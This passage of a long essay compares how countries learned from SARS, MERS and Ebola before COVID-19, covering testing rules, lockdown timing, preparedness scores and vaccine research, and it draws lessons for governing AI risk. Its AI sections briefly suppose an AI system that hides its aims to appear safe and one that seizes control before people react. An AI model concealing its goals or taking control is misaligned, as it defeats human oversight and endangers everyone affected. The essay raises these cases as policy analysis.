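| Ebola in West Africa, 2014–16 | About 28,600 | About 11,300 | Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone | WHO's emergencies programme and outside evaluations of national readiness (both 2016), Liberia's public health institute (2017) |
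| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | 186 | 38 | Hospitals in and around Seoul | Emergency approval of tests, a stronger disease control agency, more isolation wards |

The International Health Regulations require governments to tell WHO within 24 hours about an event that might become an international emergency, and they allow WHO's director-general to declare one. WHO reported the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August, and it was heavily criticized for the delay. In 2020 it declared an emergency over COVID-19 one month after the first report.

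Ebola returned to Guinea in February 2021, and this time the outbreak ended within five months, after 23 cases and 12 deaths. A vaccine existed by then, so better institutions explain only part of the improvement. It is hard to tell how much the region's experience with Ebola helped against COVID-19, because its population is mostly young and its laboratories tested few people.

### South Korea's rule for approving tests

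On 4 May 2015 a businessman flew home to South Korea from Bahrain. He fell ill and went to three hospitals, where nobody suspected MERS. He infected 28 people, and another patient infected 85. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) attributes 153 of the country's 186 cases to five patients. Each day that such a patient went undiagnosed could add many cases.

Testing was slow to expand. At first one government agency ran every MERS test. According to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, it brought in 17 local government laboratories on 30 May, five commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, but the laboratories still could not meet demand.

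That summer, medical experts called for the South Korean government to be able to let hospitals use unapproved medical products in an emergency, as the US government already could. The government wrote a narrower version of this power into its medical device regulations. Manufacturers normally have to put a new test through a full review before anyone can use it, but the new clauses let the drug regulator waive that review during a public health emergency if the disease control agency asks it to. Officials first used the procedure in August 2016, for MERS and Zika tests, so they had some practice with it before 2020.

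South Korean officials opened the procedure for approving COVID-19 tests at the end of January 2020 and had an approved kit in use on 4 February. By the end of February, the country could run more than 15,000 tests a day, as *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management* reports.

The United States approved its first test on the same day, 4 February. By 25 February it had tested 425 people, while South Korea had tested over 35,000. Kim's explanation is that each country had designed its rule for the event that prompted it. The American rule dates from 2004 and was a response to the anthrax attacks of 2001. Officials developed it mainly to get medicines to whole cities quickly. The Korean rule covered only medical devices such as test kits. When vaccines arrived, American regulators authorized them promptly, and South Korea was much slower.

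Kim's comparison probably gives the rules too much weight. South Korea had far more suspected cases to test than the United States because a large outbreak began in the city of Daegu in mid-February. The American delay also had more immediate causes. The kits the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to state laboratories had a faulty component, and until 29 February other laboratories could not use their own tests without the regulator's prior approval. Still, private companies in South Korea were making approved kits before the Daegu outbreak began, which was the purpose of the reform.

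By 1 July 2020 South Korea had reported fewer than 300 deaths from COVID-19. Britain, with about 30 per cent more people, had reported more than 40,000. Testing alone cannot explain a gap that large. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* describes other changes after MERS: hospitals had more isolation wards, sales of face masks had more than doubled, and people followed health advice more closely than in 2015. These changes make it harder to say what the testing rule achieved, but they too followed MERS.

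### Taiwan's command centre

Taiwan's SARS outbreak had 668 likely cases and 181 deaths according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*, but WHO's final table, which left out several hundred doubtful cases, lists 346 cases and 37 deaths. The worst moment came in April 2003, when the authorities sealed off Hoping Hospital in Taipei with about a thousand patients, staff and visitors inside.

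The following year the government set up a national health command centre. Its Central Epidemic Command Center, which officials activate during an outbreak, can direct every ministry involved. In an ordinary government, the health ministry would have to negotiate with the ministries responsible for borders, schools and industry.

Taiwanese officials acted before anyone had identified the new virus. On 31 December 2019 they began health checks on board flights from Wuhan. From 5 January they screened for 26 known viruses in recent arrivals from the city who had a fever or a respiratory illness, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. They activated the command centre on 20 January, one day before Taiwan found its first case. In the first 50 days of the outbreak, the centre coordinated more than 100 measures, including the manufacture and rationing of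 masks.

*A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation* reports that every airport in Taiwan had screened passengers for fever since 2004. Fever screening suited SARS, but it misses people who carry COVID-19 without symptoms. The paper also records that on 7 February 2020 Taiwan barred foreigners who had been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao in the previous 14 days, and required residents returning from the mainland to stay at home for 14 days. The home quarantine applied whether or not a traveller felt ill, so it did not rely on the new virus resembling SARS.

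*How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19* (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that Taiwan, with about 23 million people, had 440 cases and seven deaths by 6 June 2020, and no local infection since 13 April. When a large outbreak began in May 2021, only about 1 per cent of the population had received a dose of vaccine, and roughly 800 people died by the end of the summer. Like South Korea, Taiwan had prepared very well to contain a virus but less well to vaccinate people.

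### Britain's exercises

Britain had one confirmed case of SARS and three of Ebola, and none of these patients infected anyone else in the country. Its officials learned about such diseases mostly from other countries' outbreaks and from exercises in which they rehearsed their response to an imaginary epidemic.

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the United Kingdom's public inquiry into COVID-19, concludes that the country prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It treated a large outbreak as inevitable and aimed mainly to manage the casualties. Officials never revised it, so it included nothing from MERS or the West African Ebola outbreak. It also left out what other countries had learned from SARS. The government abandoned the strategy almost immediately in 2020. Matt Hancock, the health secretary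 at the time, called it "woefully inadequate".

Planning for influenza could still have helped against a coronavirus, since both spread through the air and fill hospitals. The bigger problem was that planners assumed nobody could stop the spread. According to Hallett, governments in East Asia believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure, so they built it. British laboratories and contact tracers could handle only a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection. After Ebola, England added special treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total.

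British officials had good advice. An exercise in June 2003, after the country's first SARS case, pointed to the need for contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and a plan for care homes. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency recorded that other countries had controlled SARS through tracing and isolation, without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test.

In February 2016 health officials held Exercise Alice, based on a fictional MERS outbreak in England that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and did not complete the paper or the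 planning for quarantine. Separate work on how East Asian countries used quarantine stopped when the department cut back its workload.

A much larger exercise, Cygnus, followed that October. Over three days, more than 950 people from across government and the health service responded to a simulated influenza pandemic that had infected up to half the population and would kill between 200,000 and 400,000. The organizers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. When a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, nobody mentioned that conclusion. The committee asked officials to consider more radical ways of controlling transmission, but the officials left these out of their work plan. The committee did not meet again, and the board in charge of the work held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019. In June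 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete.

Many of the officials involved had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. Two ministers told the inquiry that this planning had helped in 2020, because it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff and a better understanding of supply chains. Hallett gives the Brexit planning limited weight as an excuse, because the work on Cygnus was already late and would have missed its deadline anyway. Officials had also put off long-term work to deal with at least 32 other emergencies since 2009.

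The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was mild. The UK barely needed its stockpiles, and a review called the response proportionate and effective. Hallett concludes that the pandemic gave governments a false sense of security, although the review had warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff.

Better preparation would certainly have helped, but nobody can say how much. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports Jeremy Hunt's claim that Britain, where he was health secretary from 2012 to 2018, might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from abroad. Even if ministers had read the paper on South Korea, they would have had to pay for laboratories and tracing staff that might sit idle for years.

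### An American rehearsal

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In its scenario, tourists returning from China carried a new influenza virus that infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report that October described federal agencies that were unsure who was in charge and a country that could not make enough protective equipment and medicines for itself, and both problems recurred in the spring of 2020.

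Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus. It ended only five months before the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19, which left little time to build factories or change laws. However, the shortages it exposed were not new, and American officials can have had little doubt about them when the real pandemic began.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted deaths

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics. A team led by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered 140 questions about each country and scored it out of 100 based on the answers. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second. Both then had very high death rates from COVID-19, and people soon used the index to argue that preparedness was worthless or that nobody knew how to measure it.

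Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, compared the scores with deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores had somewhat more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a model that also included age, the score no longer predicted deaths, while each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths. Higher scores also did little to explain which countries found their first case sooner, which depended mainly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China.

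These comparisons were unfair to well-prepared countries. A government that tests widely and records causes of death carefully will report more COVID-19 deaths than one that does neither. Worldwide, excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 were 2.74 times the reported COVID-19 deaths, according to *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. Rich countries also have older populations, and the virus reached many of them earlier. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the odd result to these three causes.

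The correlation between countries' scores and their deaths could reverse depending only on when it was measured. In Britain and the larger EU countries, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55).

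*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* applies two of the corrections in turn to deaths in the first 300 days after each country's first reported case. Each 10 per cent increase on the index was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths. After a correction for unreported deaths, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and after a further correction for age, with 10 per cent fewer. Only the last association is close to being statistically distinguishable from zero.

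The largest of these studies, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), covers 183 countries. It divides each country's estimated excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation between index scores and excess death rates was a negligible 0.11 before this adjustment for age and −0.39 after it. With national income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79.

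This result is less certain than it looks. It did not appear when Ledesma and colleagues used the excess death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. Many poor countries do not register deaths reliably, so the result depends on which statistical model is used to estimate the missing deaths. The main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out when the pandemic was almost two years old, so the result does not show that anyone could have predicted the outcome in 2019. Several of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which has an interest in the index doing well.

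The parts of the index are more informative than the total. Government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with the adjusted death ratio, at −0.60. The correlation for having an emergency plan was −0.27. The correlation for having practised the response in exercises was only −0.12, which could easily be chance. Britain fits this pattern, since it held many exercises but acted on few of them.

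Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, cast more doubt on the scores. Across 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the index mostly measures the general capacity of a country's institutions. Their sample leaves out most poor countries, which lacked complete records, and splitting it into smaller groups makes any real effect harder to detect.

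According to PHCC, a public health research centre in New Zealand, higher scores strongly predicted lower mortality in countries that are not islands, but had no meaningful relationship with mortality in island countries. An island can close its border and keep a virus out even if it scores poorly on laboratories and hospital capacity.

### Places that suffered and places that watched

Geography and capable government could also explain the success of Taiwan and South Korea, apart from anything they learned from earlier outbreaks. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea is nearly one, because almost nobody crosses its land border with the North. New Zealand, which had a single SARS case in 2003, also kept deaths very low in 2020 by closing its border.

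South Korea's history is the best evidence that suffering an earlier outbreak improved a country's response to the next one. In 2003 the country had three cases of SARS and no deaths, and the government set up a disease control agency the next year. In 2015 that agency was too slow to contain MERS. In 2020 South Korea was among the fastest countries to test for COVID-19. Location and wealth can't explain the improvement, because the country was in the same place and already rich in 2015. This is only one country, though, and MERS was still fresh in people's memories.

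Countries that had suffered a bad outbreak did not always respond well to the next one. China, which had most of the world's SARS cases, later built an online system for reporting infections directly to the national authorities, but officials in Wuhan kept early COVID-19 cases out of it. Canada created a national public health agency after SARS killed 44 people there, but still reported more than 8,000 deaths from COVID-19 by 1 July 2020.

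On balance, the record suggests that not all governments ignored the warnings, and that those that had suffered a serious outbreak were more likely to turn its lessons into laws, staff and equipment. Britain had written down similar lessons but dropped them when something more urgent came up. No study cited here compares all the places hit by SARS or MERS with similar places that were not, so the size of the effect is unknown.

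If AI follows the same pattern, a serious accident will mostly change the country or company that suffers it. Others may investigate it thoroughly and then do little. Mild incidents could even increase complacency, as swine flu did in Britain, if developers get through them easily and conclude that their safeguards work.

The reforms would probably also be narrow. South Korea and Taiwan had prepared for a coronavirus, and the next pandemic was a coronavirus, so they didn't need to generalize much. The rule the United States made after the anthrax attacks is a closer comparison for AI, because the next emergency was of a different kind. The rule did little for testing but worked well for vaccines.

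Governments can learn from disasters in other countries. South Korea took the idea of emergency approval from a US law written after an attack on Americans, but only after MERS had killed people in South Korean hospitals.

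## From dismissal to lockdown in early 2020

Taiwan and South Korea acted before the virus was spreading freely within their borders, but most governments in Europe and North America waited until it was. Then, in about three weeks of March 2020, they shut schools and shops and told hundreds of millions of people to stay at home. Krakovna had written mostly about the delay. Sammy Martin, another writer on AI risk, thought strategists had more to learn from the sudden shift to lockdown, because so few of them had expected it.

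### The turn in three countries

| | Italy | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cases announced | 30 January | 31 January | 21 January |
| A late reassurance | 27 February: the leader of a governing party goes for a drink in Milan to show that life goes on | 3 March: the prime minister says he shook hands with everybody at a hospital | 26 February: the president says cases will soon be close to zero |
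| First broad measures | 23 February: the government seals off 11 northern towns | 16 March: the government advises against non-essential contact | 16 March: the White House advises against gatherings of more than ten |
| Stay-at-home order | 9 March, whole country | 23 March, whole country | From 19 March, state by state |

The Italian politician, Nicola Zingaretti, announced nine days after his drink that he had the virus. Italy's government closed off the first towns within two days of discovering an outbreak there, but took another two weeks to restrict the whole country, by which time 463 people had died. British ministers, who could follow all this on the news, ordered their own lockdown two weeks after Italy's, when 335 deaths had been reported. So they acted slightly earlier in their epidemic than the Italians had, but with far more warning.

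In Britain, the scientists were alarmed before the prime minister's office was. SAGE, the expert committee that advises the government in emergencies, first met on 22 January (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that SAGE had conveyed the urgency but that not everyone in Downing Street had grasped it. He pointed out that the reported numbers were still small in mid-March. They were small partly because Britain tested so few people, and on 12 March the government stopped routine testing of people with symptoms outside hospitals.

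At a meeting the next day David Halpern, president of the Behavioural Insights Team, which advised the government on how people behave, wrote "We are not ready" in capitals on a piece of paper. The Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023) reports that Ben Warner, a data specialist in Downing Street, wrote an obscene note to the same effect. SAGE had been meeting for seven weeks by then. The scene recalls Latané and Darley's students in the smoke-filled room, though two notes can't show how many others at the meeting were privately worried.

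The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* judges the response of Britain's four governments "too little, too late". By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had thought, and that merely slowing the spread would risk overwhelming hospitals. Ministers issued advice on 16 March and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry finds that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one.

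The inquiry says the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. According to modelling it cites, this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* puts this at 48 per cent of the first wave's deaths.

That is less than estimates of how fast infections were growing would suggest. Most estimates of the doubling time in mid-March were around three to five days, which would multiply infections by 2.6 to 5 in a week. But if deaths in the first wave were proportional to the number of people infected when the lockdown began, a 48 per cent reduction implies that infections slightly less than doubled in the week before it. One likely reason is that many people had already begun to stay at home. How much they did so without an order matters a great deal to Martin's argument.

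### The predictions that failed

On 27 February Martin wrote that the outbreak was partly a test run for an existential risk. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 19 per cent chance that the virus would spread to billions of people. In June he returned to the idea in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*. He accepted that governments had prepared badly and started slowly, as Krakovna and many others had said. But he was surprised by how forcefully governments and ordinary people reacted once the danger was close, and he collected predictions to show that others had been surprised too.

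The economist Robin Hanson warned on 19 March that governments which copied only "a few surface features" of China's policy should not have high hopes. Martin took him to mean that most countries could not suppress the virus without measures as harsh as Wuhan's. Two months later, countries from New Zealand to Germany had suppressed it with much milder measures. British government modellers had expected London to run out of intensive care beds, but it did not. Tara Kirk Sell, a specialist in health security, said in a podcast that she had doubted stay-at-home orders would be possible in the United States.

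Wei Dai made the gloomiest forecast, predicting on 1 March that half the world would catch the virus and that between 190 and 760 million people would die. WHO estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths up to the end of 2023, so even his lowest figure was more than eight times too high.

Dai's mistake is poor evidence for a strong reaction, though, because he mostly overestimated how deadly the virus was. If half of the world's 7.8 billion people caught it, his range implies that it would kill 5 to 20 per cent of them. Most later estimates for rich countries in 2020 lie between about 0.5 and 1 per cent. At those rates, the same number of infections would have caused 20 to 40 million deaths, which is not far from what happened. His figure for infections was not far off either. Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that 44 per cent of the world's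 population had caught the virus by November 2021, before Omicron spread.

Martin knew that early estimates of severity had been too high. He later calculated from British figures that about 2.3 per cent of infected people had gone to hospital, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent feared in early March. He argued that this overestimate could not explain the failed predictions about how many people would catch the virus or what governments would do. He was right about governments, and about infections in the spring of 2020, but over the whole pandemic the reaction mostly delayed infections. The delay saved many lives because vaccines arrived in the meantime.

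Martin's British example also needs some correction. He wrote that behavioural scientists advising the government had been nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, and that their doubts were one reason for the delay. People complied better than expected, and the Behavioural Insights Team says that there was strong evidence at the time that most would. It quotes Boris Johnson, the prime minister, as saying that his chief scientific and medical advisers had repeatedly warned him of "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people tire of restrictions. The team has its own reputation to protect in this dispute. But Hallett also criticizes a lack of accountability for the advice on fatigue, so it would be unfair to blame the behavioural scientists alone for it.

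Martin also went looking for failures, which further weakens the list. He notes that the superforecasters and Metaculus forecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. Reported deaths did stay below that, but excess deaths were more than twice as high. Pessimism was therefore common among the people Martin read, many of whom worried about AI, but not universal.

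### Why pessimists missed it

Martin called the pattern the "Morituri Nolumus Mori effect", after a joke motto in a Terry Pratchett novel that means "we who are about to die don't want to". A plainer name is the "late strong reaction", because people act forcefully, but only once a danger is visibly close. The reaction doesn't require foresight, and it fades when the danger seems to recede.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert had described the corresponding mistake in 2016. He called it "sleepwalk bias", the unspoken assumption that people will walk into a disaster without changing course. In a comment on Martin's essay, he connected it with what the social theorist Jon Elster calls the "younger sibling syndrome", the tendency of people to credit themselves more readily than others with the ability to think ahead and adapt. One reader admitted that he had made this mistake, planning to sit out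 the epidemic in his flat while expecting everyone else to carry on as usual until the hospitals were full.

Martin asked Schubert whether the idea of a late but strong reaction had helped him to predict anything. Schubert quoted an economist friend, who had said on 9 March that most rich countries would not have very high mortality, "but only due to drastic measures". The friend predicted the measures well, but predicted mortality in Italy, Britain and the United States less accurately. The remark is stronger evidence for the idea than most of the other evidence, because the friend made it before the lockdowns.

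In a 2020 interview that Martin quotes, Ord said that the measures and the public support for them should make people more confident that "when the stakes are high we can take decisive action". He later became less optimistic.

Before the pandemic, the philosopher William MacAskill had given a theoretical reason for similar confidence. If Americans care only about themselves, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point still saves about 3 million of their lives in expectation, since there are over 300 million of them. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that US agencies use, that is worth some $30 trillion to them. MacAskill concluded that people would have to be making wildly irrational decisions to let the risk stay high. But by the same reasoning, governments would have paid for masks and laboratories before 2020, and most did not, so the pandemic supports his optimism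 only for dangers that people can already see.

### A loop that holds R near 1

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Without precautions, R for the original virus was about 3. In the spring of 2020 it settled close to 1 in the United States, and several bloggers found this suspicious because there is no biological reason for it to stop there.

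Martin adopted their explanation, a feedback loop that works much like a thermostat. When cases rise, people are frightened and see fewer others, and governments add restrictions, so R falls below 1 and cases decline. People then relax and governments lift the restrictions, so contact increases and R rises again.

Suppose that R is 3 when people behave normally and falls in proportion to their contacts, and that each round of infection takes five days. An outbreak starts with 1,000 infections. Nobody reacts at first, so the next three rounds bring 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 new infections.

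Now the hospitals are filling up, and people cut their contacts by three-quarters, which lowers R to 0.75. The next three rounds bring about 20,000, 15,000 and 11,000 infections. When the news improves, people go back to half their normal contacts. R rises to 1.5, and infections climb to 17,000 and then almost 26,000, which frightens people again. Infections ended those five rounds roughly where they began, so the average R (the geometric mean) was about 0.99, although R was never 1 in any round.

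The loop keeps infections from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't cap the total toll. In this example, infections stay between 11,000 and 27,000 a round for as long as the cycle lasts, and they would stay at a higher level if the public tolerated more deaths. In the United States, which Martin expected to remain stuck in the loop, about 350,000 people died of COVID-19 in 2020.

A reaction of fixed strength also works only against some diseases. Martin imagined one virus with an initial R of 1.5 to 2, which the same measures would have suppressed completely, and another with an initial R of 8, which they could not have stopped. Cutting contacts by three-quarters would lower the second virus's R only to 2, so infections would still double with each round of transmission.

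Planned measures can reduce transmission further than people's reactions to case numbers would alone. Martin put R at 0.6 to 0.8 during European lockdowns and at 0.4 in Wuhan, well below the level at which those reactions would have held it. In Britain, however, the government was also reacting to case numbers. It imposed the first lockdown without a plan for ending it, and in July 2020 it lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was risky. Cases rose in the autumn, and ministers responded with weak measures and then a second national lockdown on 5 November. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concludes that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the second one shorter or unnecessary. Scotland's government brought in strict local measures more quickly that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown.

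This was probably not the first such loop in history, though Martin wondered whether it was, since earlier societies had no daily case counts. In a 2007 study of the 1918 influenza pandemic in American cities, the epidemiologists Martin Bootsma and Neil Ferguson found signs that people had also cut their contacts when deaths were high. People may have learned enough from newspapers and funerals to react without daily counts.

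### How much people did without orders

People in the United States largely stayed at home before governments told them to, which suggests that fear changed their behaviour more than government orders did. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location records to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring places under different rules. Visits fell by 60 per cent, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall.

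Their method measures the added local effect of an order. It cannot separate private fear from the effect of school closures, presidential advice or the news that a nearby city had locked down. It also counts trips to shops rather than infections.

On 16 March the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact. Six days later, a letter quoted in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* complained that London's shopping areas had been busy all weekend and that people were confused by the advice or ignoring it. On the evening of 23 March, 27 million people watched the prime minister order them to stay at home. Busy streets are easier to notice than people who stay at home, so the letter does not prove that the advice had failed, but it shows why ministers did not want to rely on it.

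Sweden is the usual test of voluntary caution, because its government closed few businesses and relied mostly on recommendations. Martin pointed out that the virus did not spread explosively there. By 1 July 2020 Sweden had reported about 520 deaths per million people, fewer than Britain but more than ten times as many as neighbouring Norway, which had imposed strict measures on 12 March. Apparently, voluntary caution could prevent the worst outcome in a trusting, well-informed country but still leave it with many more deaths per person than a country whose government acted early.

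Estimates of the lockdowns' effect vary enormously. Martin cited a study from Imperial College London which estimated that measures in Europe had saved about 3 million lives by early May 2020. Its model allowed transmission to change only on the dates when governments introduced measures, so it attributed the effects of whatever people were already doing to those measures. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed a much larger body of research in 2023 and concluded that social distancing rules and lockdowns had reduced transmission considerably, with stricter measures working better. The review did not weigh the benefits against the costs.

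### The case that governments overreacted

The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke called lockdowns an enormous policy failure. In *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, they pooled earlier studies and estimated that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2 per cent compared with recommendations alone. They believed that people had mostly protected themselves, and that the orders had added large economic and social costs for very little benefit.

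Herby and his colleagues therefore agree with Martin that frightened people change their behaviour without much help from the state. Martin found this reassuring, while they saw it as a reason for governments to do less.

Their estimate is probably too low. They left out epidemiological models and studies of whether early lockdowns worked better than late ones, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found the largest benefit in locking down early. Places with bad outbreaks also tended to impose strict rules in response, which can make strict rules look useless. The inquiry rejects the claim that locking down on 23 March was wrong. It argues that the growth in infections would otherwise have caused an unacceptable loss of life. But Hallett does not advocate lockdowns in *Module 2 Report*, and she thinks earlier measures might have avoided one. On that view, the government's delay is why the lockdown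 was so severe.

Herby, Jonung and Hanke wrote about the pandemic, but their argument could also apply to AI. After a frightening incident, a government might ban whole classes of useful systems and keep the ban in place long after anyone could justify it. The halt in American nuclear construction after Three Mile Island makes this easy to believe. Their claim that the orders were unnecessary applies poorly to AI. People avoided crowded rooms because they might catch the virus themselves, but a company that deploys a dangerous AI system may profit from it while strangers bear most of the risk, so its voluntary caution is likely to be insufficient.

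### Whether AI would set off the same reaction

Martin sketched how a late but strong reaction to AI might unfold. Over a couple of years, some warning sign gets slightly worse every day. Safety researchers raise the alarm and most people ignore them. Smaller disasters occur, as SARS and MERS did, and nobody learns from them, while governments and news organizations say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, perhaps without any new information, and governments restrict AI development just before the crisis or just after it is too late.

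He thought the sudden change was plausible because experts often share an alarm privately but play it down in public to avoid causing panic. Once a few speak openly, the rest can follow within days. If so, a little warning is worth much more than the record of the preceding years would suggest.

But the loop that restrained the virus may not work for AI. It depended on people seeing the danger, at least roughly, in daily counts of cases and deaths. There is no such count for AI, and a system that hides its aims would look safe even when it was dangerous. Martin himself suggested that people's reactions to disease may draw on old instincts such as disgust, which an unfamiliar technology might not arouse.

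People also learned within two or three weeks whether their precautions were working. If governments paused AI development, no falling case count would show that the pause was working. The danger would fail to materialize, as sceptics would have predicted anyway, and support for the pause could fade for that reason alone.

A gradual takeoff might well give people months to adjust, and AI is more likely to meet this condition than the others. But the loop works by overshooting. In the numerical example, people reacted only after infections had grown 27-fold, and society could survive the delay because no single round of infection was fatal to it. If an AI system seized control during an equivalent delay, people would not get a second cycle in which to respond.

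I think the first commenter on the essay raised the most serious difficulty. Staying at home protected the people who did it as well as others, which is why millions of individuals did so without coordination. Self-interest may also explain why governments did little in January and February, when preparing would mainly have helped other people later. Nobody can protect themselves from a powerful AI by declining to use it, so the part of the response driven by individual fear would be mostly missing. The response would have to come from governments and companies, which were slower than individuals in 2020.

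Schubert's list of reasons why late reactions fail includes several of these problems. A catastrophe can arrive too fast, or people may be unable to tell whether it is coming, which he said might be the case with general AI. Voters may have more immediate concerns. Countries may be in conflict, or each may hope that others will do the work. The problem may also be technically harder than anyone thought, in which case a forceful reaction does not help much.

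Another commenter endorsed the theory that leaders in a crisis adopt whatever policies are "lying around in prestigious places", so work that everyone ignores today could matter a great deal later. A later, more pessimistic reader expected restrictions on AI to last a few years at most, because researchers would keep getting more capability from the same computing power and highly persuasive AI systems might weaken any law that governments passed.

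## Fast vaccines and the AI bodies modelled on them

A volunteer in Seattle received the first trial dose of a COVID-19 vaccine on 16 March 2020, the day the British government first advised people to avoid non-essential contact. The American company Moderna and US government scientists had settled the vaccine's design on 13 January, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorized the Moderna vaccine on 18 December, a week after they authorized a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech.

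Ord recalls in *The Precipice Revisited* that the expert consensus was that a COVID-19 vaccine would take at least a couple of years. He gives the previous record as ten years, which is too long, because a mumps vaccine took about four years in the 1960s. Developing a COVID-19 vaccine in one year was still a huge improvement.

### Research that followed SARS and MERS

Coronaviruses enter human cells using a surface protein called the spike, and every major COVID-19 vaccine trains the immune system to recognize it. The spike changes shape as it enters a cell. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape, but a spike made in a laboratory easily flips into the later one.

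In 2017 researchers working on MERS found that they could hold the spike in its earlier shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, a stiff one. *Proscan*, a paper on protein design, reports that this also worked on other coronaviruses and that most approved COVID-19 vaccines use it. *Single-component, self-assembling, protein nanoparticles presenting the receptor binding domain and stabilized spike* notes that the SARS virus was one of those coronaviruses. When the genome of the new virus appeared in January 2020, designers could make the same two changes at the matching places in its spike.

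They also had ways to deliver it. Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making the spike, so a manufacturer can switch to a new virus by changing the instructions. The vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca, which lacks the two prolines, carries the gene for the spike inside a harmless chimpanzee cold virus. The Oxford scientists had already used that virus for an experimental MERS vaccine. In a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), one of them describes working on the MERS vaccine at the beginning of 2020, along with vaccines for Lassa, Nipah and influenza.

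So scientists had acted on a warning that most governments neglected, although governments paid for much of the work. The British health department, which never assigned the actions from Exercise Alice to anyone, was the first to fund Oxford's MERS vaccine. Later money came from CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines that governments and charities launched in 2017 in response to Ebola. Research was probably easier to keep going than other preparations because it was cheap and the scientists had their own reasons to continue. The Oxford researcher's post depended entirely on competitive grants, while nobody's career depended in the same way on a paper about quarantine in South Korea.

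The research also applied to the new virus better than the practice of isolating only the visibly ill did, because the spike protein was similar enough in all three viruses for the same technique to work.

Research alone did not produce a finished vaccine for MERS, though. The disease has killed 947 of the 2,627 people with confirmed infections, and regulators have still not approved a vaccine for it, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*. With so few cases, a company would struggle to test a vaccine or make money from it.

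### Governments paid before they knew

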